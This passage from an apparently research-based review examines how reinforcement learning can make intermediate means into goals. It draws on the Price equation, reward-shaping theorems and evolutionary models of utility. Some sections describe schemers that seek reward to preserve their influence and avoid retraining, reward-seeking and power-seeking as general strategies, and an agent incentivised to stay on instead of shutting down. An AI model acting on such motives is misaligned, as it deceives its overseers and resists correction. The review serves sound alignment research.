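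To test whether the model had learned to follow suggestions, they asked it each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and measured how often its answer changed with the suggestion. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, the effect was close to zero. In every condition, the sum of the changes implied by the Price equation over training was within 0.033 of the measured change.

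This experiment is weaker evidence for the spread of useless traits than the simulation is. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying suggestions that are right 50% of the time earns twice as much reward as guessing. Copying was a shortcut that helped in training but failed in the test, so it is more like collecting keys than making unnecessary backups. The experiment also had no long sequence of actions, so it does not show the effect of delay.

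The researchers also tracked 15 internal features of another small model during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that initially went with correct answers generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, though accuracy continued to improve. The researchers trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, which made the transmission term zero. Their results therefore confirm the selection term for internal features, but the experiment could not have detected a change in how the model internally produces the same output.

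Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened. It holds exactly for any update, so a good match shows mainly that they estimated its terms accurately. Forecasting the course of training would also require knowing how the covariance will change as the model learns.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to identify the causes of such changes. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the pressure behind a harmful trait. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such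 as seeking reward.

### Why varied tasks might favour general strategies

Alexander Meinke, one of the developers of that framework, had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026). The toy model divides a language model's attempts into those with reasoning about how to get reward and those without it. Each kind of attempt has its own success rate in each environment (type of training task), and both rates can rise to 100%.

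The kind of attempt that succeeds more often becomes more common, as in the formula for backups. At the same time, each kind improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can come to dominate if it starts with a higher success rate and the alternative does not improve too fast. It can also dominate from an equal start if it improves fast enough.

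Adding environments favors general skills because practice at them can transfer between environments. Suppose that practice at working out what a grader rewards counts 10% as much in every other environment, while tricks specific to one environment do not transfer. With 100 environments, the general skill gets 10.9 times as much effective practice in each environment as a specific trick. The ratio is the same if a fixed amount of training is split evenly among the environments.

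In Meinke's simulations, adding environments could offset a lower initial tendency to reason about reward. The number of environments needed rose roughly as a power of how rare the reasoning was at the start. This held when environments differed in their starting success rates and in how much learning transferred between them, as long as reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the alternatives.

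The model's result depends heavily on these assumptions. Meinke lists several unrealistic ones, including that improving at one kind of attempt does not help with the other and that each attempt either is or is not reward-seeking. The model also leaves out any penalty for extra reasoning, although some training penalises long answers. Direct measurements are mixed. In a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI, versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with the grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

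Meinke notes that his reasoning about reward would apply equally to any other pattern of thought that helps in enough environments, such as seeking power as a means to other things. On this account, variety in training weakens proxies that work only in one environment, such as collecting keys, but could strengthen intermediate goals that are useful nearly everywhere. Ngo and colleagues gave acquiring resources as an example of such a goal.

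### Motivations that selection could favour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research give a broader account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They describe an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside it that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens a pattern if the actions it causes earn high reward. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that the AI believes will lead to a particular result, which could be as large as a long-term plan or as small as a closing bracket in code.

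Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motivations would lead to behaviour that training strengthens as much as possible, and describe three kinds:

- An AI might pursue reward, or something closely connected to being selected, such as influence over how the deployed AI behaves. They call such AIs fitness-seekers.
- It might have a long-term goal that it can advance only if training leaves it with influence. It would then seek reward as a means to that goal. They call such AIs schemers.
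- It might have a patchwork of narrower motivations that together produce high reward in training. Some may apply only in certain contexts, and some may be fixed rules or routines instead of goals. They call this an optimal kludge.

All three can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if developers credibly offered an AI high reward for doing something harmful, an AI that wants reward on the current task would accept. One that wants influence after training might refuse, because accepting could lead developers to retrain it.

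An intermediate goal is usually one part of the patchwork. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of gathering resources in coding tasks, which eventually leads to reward. They argue that training would have to combine this goal with other motivations, because an AI must also use the resources well to earn the maximum reward. An AI that collects keys but has no tendency to open chests would also fall short of the maximum.

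Even an agent with the goal its developers intended can earn less than the maximum reward. If a coding agent's reward depends on passing tests and some of the tests are wrong, an agent that wants correct code will earn less on those tests than one that wants to pass every test.

Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons to expect each kind of motivation. A patchwork of narrow motivations may fail in a new environment that none of them suits, whereas a general pursuit of reward would still work, so varied training should favour the general pursuit. But a few narrow motivations might be enough if developers use only a few types of reward. Narrow motivations also allow faster decisions, because the AI does not have to work out how each action will affect its reward. This argument about speed resembles Hubinger and colleagues' argument from computation, and it would apply most strongly when the path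 from action to reward is long.

A model's starting point also affects what reward strengthens. Many current models probably never learn some ways of cheating that would earn reward, because they never try them during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about motivations, since reward can affect only those that the model happens to explore. When successes are rare, the motivation behind the first few could therefore get a large head start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a toy model of how a model's initial state affects later training.

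When an outcome comes very late, developers can reward something that comes sooner, as with the curiosity bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a company that wants to use an AI to advance AI research over many years. Since the company cannot wait for the result, it might reward the AI according to people's judgments of its progress. If the AI came to care about progress in AI, it would be because developers had designed the reward to correlate with that progress.

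### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that people should not assume an AI trained with reward will want reward. Mallen and Shlegeris summarise his view by saying that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the AI, each of which operates in particular contexts. They give Turner's example of a robot with a circuit that makes it reach for trash whenever it sees some nearby. Reward strengthened the circuit because reaching for trash worked, but the circuit contains no representation of reward.

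The GRPO formula supports part of this argument, because reward enters it only as a number that determines how much more or less likely each attempt becomes. The model does not need to observe that number or have any concept of reward. In Meinke's extreme case, a model could earn full reward by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment.

Training may still produce reward-seeking. If thinking about the grader leads to more successes, GRPO will strengthen that thinking just as it would strengthen making backups. Whether thinking about the grader spreads further than other goals or routines that lead to reward depends on what the model tries, how well each approach works and how easily it transfers.

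The order of events also matters on Turner's view. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that tries to cheat early in training, is caught a few times and stops trying. It may then never discover a subtler way to cheat that would have earned more reward. They acknowledge that their model is not very helpful if each update depends heavily on the effects of earlier ones, because the model treats training as a single selection among motivations.

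### How a means could become an end

Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot by itself explain why an instrumental goal would become terminal. Mallen and Shlegeris offer a different explanation under the heading "the instrumental becomes the terminal". They consider an AI that seeks reward only because it serves a long-term goal. Throughout training, getting reward is the best way to advance that goal, so the AI never uses the reasoning that would lead it to abandon reward in other circumstances. That reasoning might weaken, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake. Fitness-Seekers adds that the reasoning might never develop at all.

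The same argument could apply to earlier steps in a task. Suppose an agent initially collects keys because it expects to open chests, and before fetching each key it checks whether any chests will remain for it to open. In mazes with twice as many chests as keys, some always will, so the check never changes the agent's behaviour and the agent would earn just as much reward without it. If the check disappeared, the agent would fetch keys whether or not they were useful, as the one trained by Langosco and colleagues did. That result does not confirm the argument, because their agent may never have had such a check, and an imprecise value estimate could have caused the same behaviour.

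In the Price equation, withering belongs to the transmission term. The agent's actions stay the same, but the computation that produces them changes. If s measures how much the agent's pursuit of keys depends on its expectation of chests, then Δs is negative.

Reward does not directly strengthen or weaken a computation that has no effect on behaviour, so the argument needs another reason for unused reasoning to disappear. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training may favour simpler networks, which would make removing the unused part an advantage. A penalty on large weights could remove it, as could later updates that reuse the same parts of the network for something else. Without any such pressure, the reasoning might persist indefinitely. It would also persist if training regularly included situations where the best action depended on it, such as mazes with surplus keys.

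The withering argument is therefore a conjecture about how networks change, whereas the spread of correlated traits follows from the mathematics of selection. The conjecture depends on how reliably the means leads to the end, not on delay as such. If every key is eventually useful, the agent has no reason to keep the check, whether the task is long or short.

### Whether longer runs spread more incidental traits

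The Price equation has no term for the length of a run, so length can matter only by changing how attempts vary and how that variation relates to reward. We can use the task with a 90% chance of success at each stage to see what to expect, assuming that the stages are independent and that half of all attempts include a particular habit.

Suppose first that the habit makes the model certain to pass one particular stage. Attempts with the habit are then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely to succeed as those without it, and about 53% of successes include it. These figures are the same for ten stages and for fifty, but successes are so rare in the longer task that the habit's effect is much harder to detect. The correlation between habit and success is about as large as its standard error after roughly 600 attempts with ten stages, but only after about 66,000 with fifty. Until there are many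 more attempts than that, luck can easily outweigh the habit's benefit.

Longer runs also contain more incidental actions that can coincide with success by chance. Suppose 100 habits are unrelated to success, and each appears in four of eight attempts. If four attempts succeed, about 24 of the habits will be at least as concentrated in the successes as backups were in the earlier example, and about 24 will be that concentrated in the failures. An update with the same weights would raise or lower each of these by at least 12.5 percentage points. Most of these changes will cancel out over many groups, but they could last if training soon stops, or if a habit becomes so common or so rare that attempts hardly vary.

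The result is different for a habit that goes with success at every stage. Suppose half of all attempts are careful and pass each stage 95% of the time, while the rest are careless and pass 90% of the time. Suppose also that every careful attempt includes a useless backup and no careless attempt does. With ten stages, about 63% of successes include a backup. With fifty, about 94% do, because the small advantage of being careful multiplies at every stage. A useless habit tied to a general way of working, or a goal that helps at every stage, can therefore spread much more per success in a long task than in a short one.

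These results follow from assumptions that real tasks may not satisfy. For example, a model might recover from a mistake, or a grader might give partial credit. The studies above do not settle the question either. Soubki and colleagues trained models on single questions, Meinke varied the number of environments, and Huang and colleagues included the length of attempts only as a condition of their theorem. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose effects on model behaviour it plans to study. An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of rarer success by varying the number of stages while keeping the overall success rate the same.

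## Formal results on when pursuing the means defeats the end

In reward shaping, an added reward for progress can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the form the added reward must take to leave the best policy unchanged.

They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be high near the goal and low far from it. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus a bonus of

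F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. By their theorem, a policy is best with this bonus exactly when it is best without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses on a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The two γΦ(s₁) terms have opposite signs and cancel, as does each later pair, so only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount. When γ = 1, the argument also requires every run to end in a final state with a potential of zero.

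Suppose an intermediate state has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent gains 0.99 when it arrives in the intermediate state. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 1, which is worth 0.99 at the time of arrival. If it stays forever, it loses 0.01 on every step, and these losses, discounted to the time of arrival, also total 0.99. The agent therefore gains nothing from the bonus by waiting in the intermediate state or returning to it.

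The most helpful potential is the true value of each state. In slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) notes that this choice would make learning easy, because every state would have an optimal value of zero. In the row of ten states where a wrong move ends the run, each correct move would give a reward of zero, and a wrong move in state 9 would immediately give a reward of −0.9. The agent would not have to wait until the end of the row to detect a mistake. Designers seldom know the true values, so they use estimates. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to a goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

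### Rewarding progress without charging for its loss

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it received a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

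In Klassen's simpler version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than one that reaches the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step back also subtracts 3. The two steps then total −2, the same as without the bonus.

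Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any bonus without the potential-based form makes the wrong policy best in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use such a bonus safely.

The classical theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews methods that revise the added reward during training and describes the relationship between the speed of revision and the stability of learning as unresolved. Like RUDDER's guarantee, the classical theorem covers only which policies are best, not whether a learner will find one.

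### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues examine what happens when an agent earns reward for being at the means, with no matching charge for leaving. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Moving takes the agent to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the means, the reward is −1. Moving takes the agent to the end, and staying keeps it at the means.
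- At the end, the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

A policy's score is its average reward per step over the long run. An agent that always moves repeats a cycle that takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent earns 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible score. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by going to the means and staying there.

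Suppose the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward that gives 1 at the means but otherwise matches the true reward. The cycle yields 21 in proxy reward every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, whereas staying at the means yields 1 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay at the means, where its true reward is the lowest possible.

If ε is 1/15, the same proxy does no harm, because the cycle takes only 17 steps on average and yields about 1.24 proxy reward per step, which is more than staying yields.

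| Chance of leaving the common state | Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 100 | Stay at the means | 1 | −1 |
| 1 in 15 | Always move | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1 in 15 | Stay at the means | 1 | −1 |

The best policy under this proxy changes when the average cycle is 21 steps long, which corresponds to ε = 1/19.

The designer could have avoided this problem by giving the means a potential of 2, instead of using a proxy that adds 2 to the reward for every step there. The agent would then gain 2 on arrival and lose 2 on leaving, and staying would still give a reward of −1 per step. This also works for average reward, because with γ = 1 the bonuses over T steps add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which becomes negligible when divided by a large T. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*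 (2020) proves that when the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent can recover the best policy for the original reward from the values it learns.

The agent fails in this example because it can reach the end only rarely compared with how often it can collect the proxy reward. The failure doesn't come from the difficulty of carrying a late reward back to earlier steps, since the end comes one step after the means, and even an agent that maximised the proxy perfectly would stay at the means. The long wait comes before the means, but the averages would be the same if it came between the means and the end.

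### How much confusion of reward and value is too much

Marklund and colleagues use "conflation" for the underlying error of treating a state's value as if it were reward. A state's value V* is the expected sum of future rewards under the best policy, after subtracting that policy's average reward from each. Only differences in V* matter, so we can set the value of the common state to zero. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the means then has a value of about 18.6 and the end about 19.8. The means has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is nearly as high as the end's because the end comes next.

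A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with V* to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which policy is best. When β = 1, the proxy treats value entirely as reward. The proxy that pays 1 at the means has a degree of about 0.10 when M = 20 and ε = 0.01.

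Their Theorem 1 shows that even slight conflation can be disastrous in the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The proof requires ε to be below a third of the minimum degree of conflation, and M to be above 9 divided by the square of that degree. For a degree of 0.1, M would have to exceed 900, but these conditions are stricter than necessary. A direct calculation with M = 20 and ε = 0.01 shows that any degree above about 0.061 leads the agent to stay at the means. Raising ε to 1/15 raises this threshold to about 0.126. When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. A small enough degree of conflation is therefore harmless in any one version of the example with M above 1, but no degree above zero is harmless in every version.

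As conflation increases, the agent's true reward also falls suddenly rather than gradually. A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state, and one of three policies is always best: staying in the common state, staying at the means, or going round the cycle. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent's true reward drops from 0.19 a step to −1 when β passes the threshold. A designer who slowly increased the reward for the means would see no loss of performance before that point.

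### How a learned reward comes to include value

Means and ends can be conflated even if nobody deliberately rewards the means. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that the probability of choosing a clip depends on the total reward within it, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. If only the treasure has reward, the method assumes that people are indifferent between two clips that stop short of it. But people would probably prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure, and the method would then wrongly attribute reward to the squares along the way.

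Marklund and colleagues model such people as judging a clip by the rewards within it plus the value V* of the state in which it ends. When each choice is between two single steps from the same state, that state's reward is the same for both, so only the values of the states reached affect the choice. Their Theorem 2 shows that in this case, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the usual method learns V* plus a constant instead of the true reward, which is conflation with β = 1.

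The paper's Theorem 3 shows that an agent maximising this learned reward in the three-state example always ends up with a true reward of −1 per step if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed about 1.076. Unlike with the milder proxy, a higher chance of reaching the end does not protect the agent. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still exceed the threshold.

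Some evidence suggests that people do judge clips this way. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on video games with rewards learned from human demonstrations and choices between clips. They found that the person choosing preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions.

One possible remedy is to use the more realistic model of choice and learn r and V* separately. Van Roy describes this approach, but it requires the learner to work out from people's choices which preferences concern ends and which concern means. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and that even a small remaining error could cause the failure.

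### When to expect the failure

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average. Without the second property, an agent that pursued the means too much might lose little. Keys in the maze game are a milder case because the agent can collect each one only once and eventually runs out.

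The main illustration comes from Ibarz and colleagues' experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. It can finish the level only once but can stand at the top of the ladder for any length of time. The learned reward function rewarded it for being there, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, which earned reward from the learned function but not from the game.

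Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the researchers stopped updating it with new human choices. If feedback continues, people can reject clips of an agent waiting on a ladder, which should lower the reward for being there. The experiments support the claim that learned rewards can keep an agent at the means instead of the end, but they also suggest that developers can correct the reward if they notice the problem during training.

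This may be harder when the failure looks like useful work. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder partly by having patients resist a compulsion for gradually longer periods. If the learned reward function gives credit for each short period of resistance, and cured patients stop coming, the system could maximise its reward by repeating the short exercises forever. A developer could fix this fault, but the system might then stall at another intermediate step.

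They suggest that the same problem could affect even an agent whose task is to shut itself down. If it earned reward for steps towards shutting down, it could have an incentive to stay on and keep taking those steps.

### From a wrong reward to a learned goal

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for their three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. With only three states, a mixture of r and V* can match many proxies, but in a larger environment most mistakes in a reward function would not fit the formula exactly. The game examples suggest that looser forms of conflation can have similar effects, but they do not show how often this happens.

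The theorem also concerns an agent that maximises a misspecified reward. An agent trained on the true reward would lose 1 for every step it spent at the means, so training would discourage it from staying there. To apply the result to such an agent's goals, we must also assume that it has learned to value being at the means for its own sake and that training has not corrected this.

That could happen if the "stay" action did not work at the means during training. As in mazes with few keys, an agent that valued both the means and the end would then behave just like one that valued only the end, until staying became possible.

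Learned value estimates alone do not make this premise true. The TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the reward plus a potential-based bonus whose potential is the estimated value V. An actor trained on TD errors gets credit for reaching a valuable state but none for remaining there. If the means has a positive estimated value, each step of waiting there produces a negative TD error, −1 − (1 − γ)V. The estimates change during training, so the theorem for fixed potentials does not fully apply, and errors in the estimates can still mislead the agent. But the agent would be trapped as in the three-state example only if it collected high estimated value as a reward on every step, instead of using it as a prediction to judge whether its situation has improved.

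## Models and simulations of evolution acting on learners

Natural selection can make things such as food and warmth rewarding in themselves, so it could produce an agent like the one that stays at the means in the three-state example.

One reason is timing. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out that individuals cannot use fitness, meaning reproductive success, as feedback for their decisions because it plays out over a longer period than their lives.

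### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives another reason. In his model, an animal repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar food sources. Each choice yields some amount of food, which determines how quickly, on average, the animal produces offspring. An animal that judged the sources by counting its own offspring would sometimes settle on the wrong source, because it has so few offspring. Judging by the amount of food would lead to fewer mistakes, or none.

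Suppose an animal breeds once a season, and its young survive in 60% of seasons when it eats one food and in 40% when it eats another. If it tries each food for five seasons and then keeps to the one that did better, choosing at random if they tie, it will choose the worse food about 27% of the time. With 100 seasons on each food, the error rate would fall to about 0.2%. No animal lives that long, but selection acts on many animals over many generations. An inherited liking for some nutrient in the better food would let each animal choose it without having to compare the foods.

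The difficulty here comes from noise and small numbers rather than delay, since it would be just as great if the young lived or died within a day.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) proves two results about such choices. First, individuals whose utility function reflects the expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to any unknown set of odds by using a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities. Second, any rule that is optimal for all possible odds must produce the same choices as this utility function. The second result concerns only choices, so an animal could satisfy it without representing the utility of anything.

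Robson gives a reason to expect animals to inherit values rather than a fixed response to every choice. An animal that might meet any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 rules to cover every pair, but only 100 values. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. For example, a few rough rules of thumb might do nearly as well as 100 values.

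### A taste as a correction for misjudgement

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) work out which preferences would best serve an animal that misjudges how its actions affect reproduction.

Their agent makes a single decision, whether to accept an option such as eating some food. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. These probabilities vary between situations, and the agent sees only a noisy signal of each.

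The crucial assumption is that the agent converts both signals into estimated probabilities by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. This assumption is a simple way to represent the limits on what selection can build into a brain. Selection can easily make an animal slightly fonder of carrots, but giving it innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body is far harder. The animal also can't learn by trial and error how a nutrient affects births soon enough to use the knowledge.

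Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. The act of accepting adds a utility of y, which we can think of as a taste for eating. If δ is the agent's estimate of p − q, it accepts when

y + δ > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that, on average, the true difference p − q does not fall as the agent's estimate of it rises. They then prove that the best y satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

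Whenever the agent is exactly undecided, accepting and rejecting should actually be equally good on average. If that already holds without a taste, the agent should care only about success; otherwise, some taste or distaste will improve its chances.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The chance of success without eating is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is an uninformative random number between 0 and 1. If the agent treats both signals as accurate, the average true difference is 1/6 + δ/2. This is zero when δ = −1/3, so the best taste is y = 1/3.

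The table gives the chance of success with and without this taste, calculated from the example. The last column shows what happens if q later rises to 2/3, for instance because food has become plentiful and skipping a meal is safer.

| Agent | q = 1/3 | q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges q, no taste | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Misjudges q, taste of 1/3 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| Knows q, no taste | 55.6% | 72.2% |
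| Knows q, taste of 1/3 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The taste helps only an agent that misjudges q, and only in the environment it is tuned for. After the change, the agent would do better without the taste. An agent that learned q would also do better without it, in either environment.

On this account, the strength of a taste for an action depends on how badly an undecided agent misjudges the action, not on how much the action contributes to reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels note that courtship needs no utility of its own if the agent likes sex and knows what leads to it. Courtship can then remain an instrumental goal. Sex needs its own utility to the extent that the agent doesn't understand its consequences. Whether a goal is terminal or instrumental therefore depends roughly on whether the agent understands its consequences.

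They also use the model to explain temptation. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a hunting trip but poor information about whether it is safe to skip a meal. A strong taste for steak would send the hunter on too many dangerous trips, while a weak one would make the hunter skip too many meals. A hunter with a moderate taste for steak and an extra dislike of leaving visible steak uneaten would do better in both situations. Selection could therefore attach utility to the sight of food, although seeing food has no direct effect on reproduction.

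The model contains no delay, since success or failure follows one decision. Delay matters only as a possible cause of the misjudgement. A taste would help in the same way if the learner misjudged an immediate outcome for some other reason.

### Good reasoners with missing information

Poor reasoning is not necessary either. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, assume an agent that draws correct conclusions from everything it observes, such as the position and strength of its prey. The agent lacks only some facts that have stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy.

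If the agent knew those facts as well, it would do best to care only about offspring. If instead its utility could depend on every detail of what it observes, selection could attach utility to the best action in each situation. The agent would then be an automaton, and this case resembles the view that training produces habits without goals. Rayo and Robson think humans fit neither description, because people lack important information about fitness and constantly adjust their choices to what they infer.

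For the remaining case, they prove that a utility function of the form

U = y + α(x, s)

leads the agent to the action it would choose if it had all the information. Here y is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, x is the agent's action, s is the information that only evolution has accumulated, and α is an inherited liking for the action. The proof requires, among other things, that each action has diminishing returns and that doing more of one action never makes another less useful.

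An agent with this utility function will accept what it estimates to be fewer offspring in exchange for more food. In the environment where its tastes evolved, this choice maximizes reproduction, because the agent's estimate leaves out food's effect on fitness. An observer who saw only the agent's reasoning might conclude that selection had failed, but the goal would stop maximizing reproduction only after the link between food and fitness had changed.

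### The optimal reward problem

These economic models describe an agent that already knows how to choose. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a general formulation for agents that have to learn. With Jonathan Sorg, they developed it further as Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The optimal reward problem is to find

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over all reward functions r in a set R

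where h is the complete history of an agent that spends its life learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average E covers both chance events and a range of possible environments. There are two searches, one inside the other. The agent searches for behaviour that earns a high internal reward in its own environment. An outer process, such as evolution, searches for the internal reward whose learners achieve the highest fitness across all the environments.

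The set R includes a reward function based only on fitness, so by definition the best reward function in R does at least as well as that one. The experiments test whether another reward function does better and, if so, which events it rewards.

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and makes the agent satiated for one step. The boxes stay in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners differ between agents.

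The agent uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. In one condition, it lives for 10,000 steps and food is always available. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and no box contains food until halfway through. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which paid a set amount depending on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes. They estimated fitness by averaging over 200 environments. These were the best rewards they found:

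| Agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, the best reward function gave a hungry agent more reward for having just opened a box than for any other hungry state. When food came late, this led the agent to "play" with the boxes for the first half of its life. It learned where the boxes were and how to move between them, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared. Under the best reward function that depended only on eating, the agent mostly waited near one box for it to close, although running back and forth between the boxes gave more food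 in most environments.

Agents with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat. As in Marklund and colleagues' example, too large a reward for the means kept them from achieving the end.

A learned value estimate would not have had the same effect in the condition with late food, because an agent that finds no food for 10,000 steps can't learn that an open box is valuable. A potential-based bonus like the one Ng and colleagues describe would not have been a reliable substitute. Singh and colleagues explain that adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, which further learning gradually erases, so the bonus would help only if its effect lasted until food appeared. The internal reward for opening boxes lasts for the agent's whole life, and the agent pursues it whether or not it leads to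 food.

The experiment does not show that a longer delay requires a larger internal reward. When the other box was closed, opening a box raised the agent's reward by 0.12 if food was always available and by 0.04 if food came late. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the search was coarse and the lifetimes differed. But the best-performing reward function still included an internal reward for opening boxes even when the agent could eat one step later.

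In their second experiment, a bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird cannot see a worm until reaching it. The bird plans ahead with no limit on depth, but its model of the world does not record where it has already looked. With a reward only for eating, it ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. The planning bird did worse because it usually got stuck expecting worms where it had found them before.

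With the best reward, the bird ate about 409 worms. This reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. An agent with an unlimited planning horizon can therefore still need an internal reward if it lacks some other ability.

### Planning depth and lifetime

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, came closer to varying delay. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, and they limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting point, the bird had to plan eight steps ahead to find any reward for eating. For each planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for actions not taken recently.

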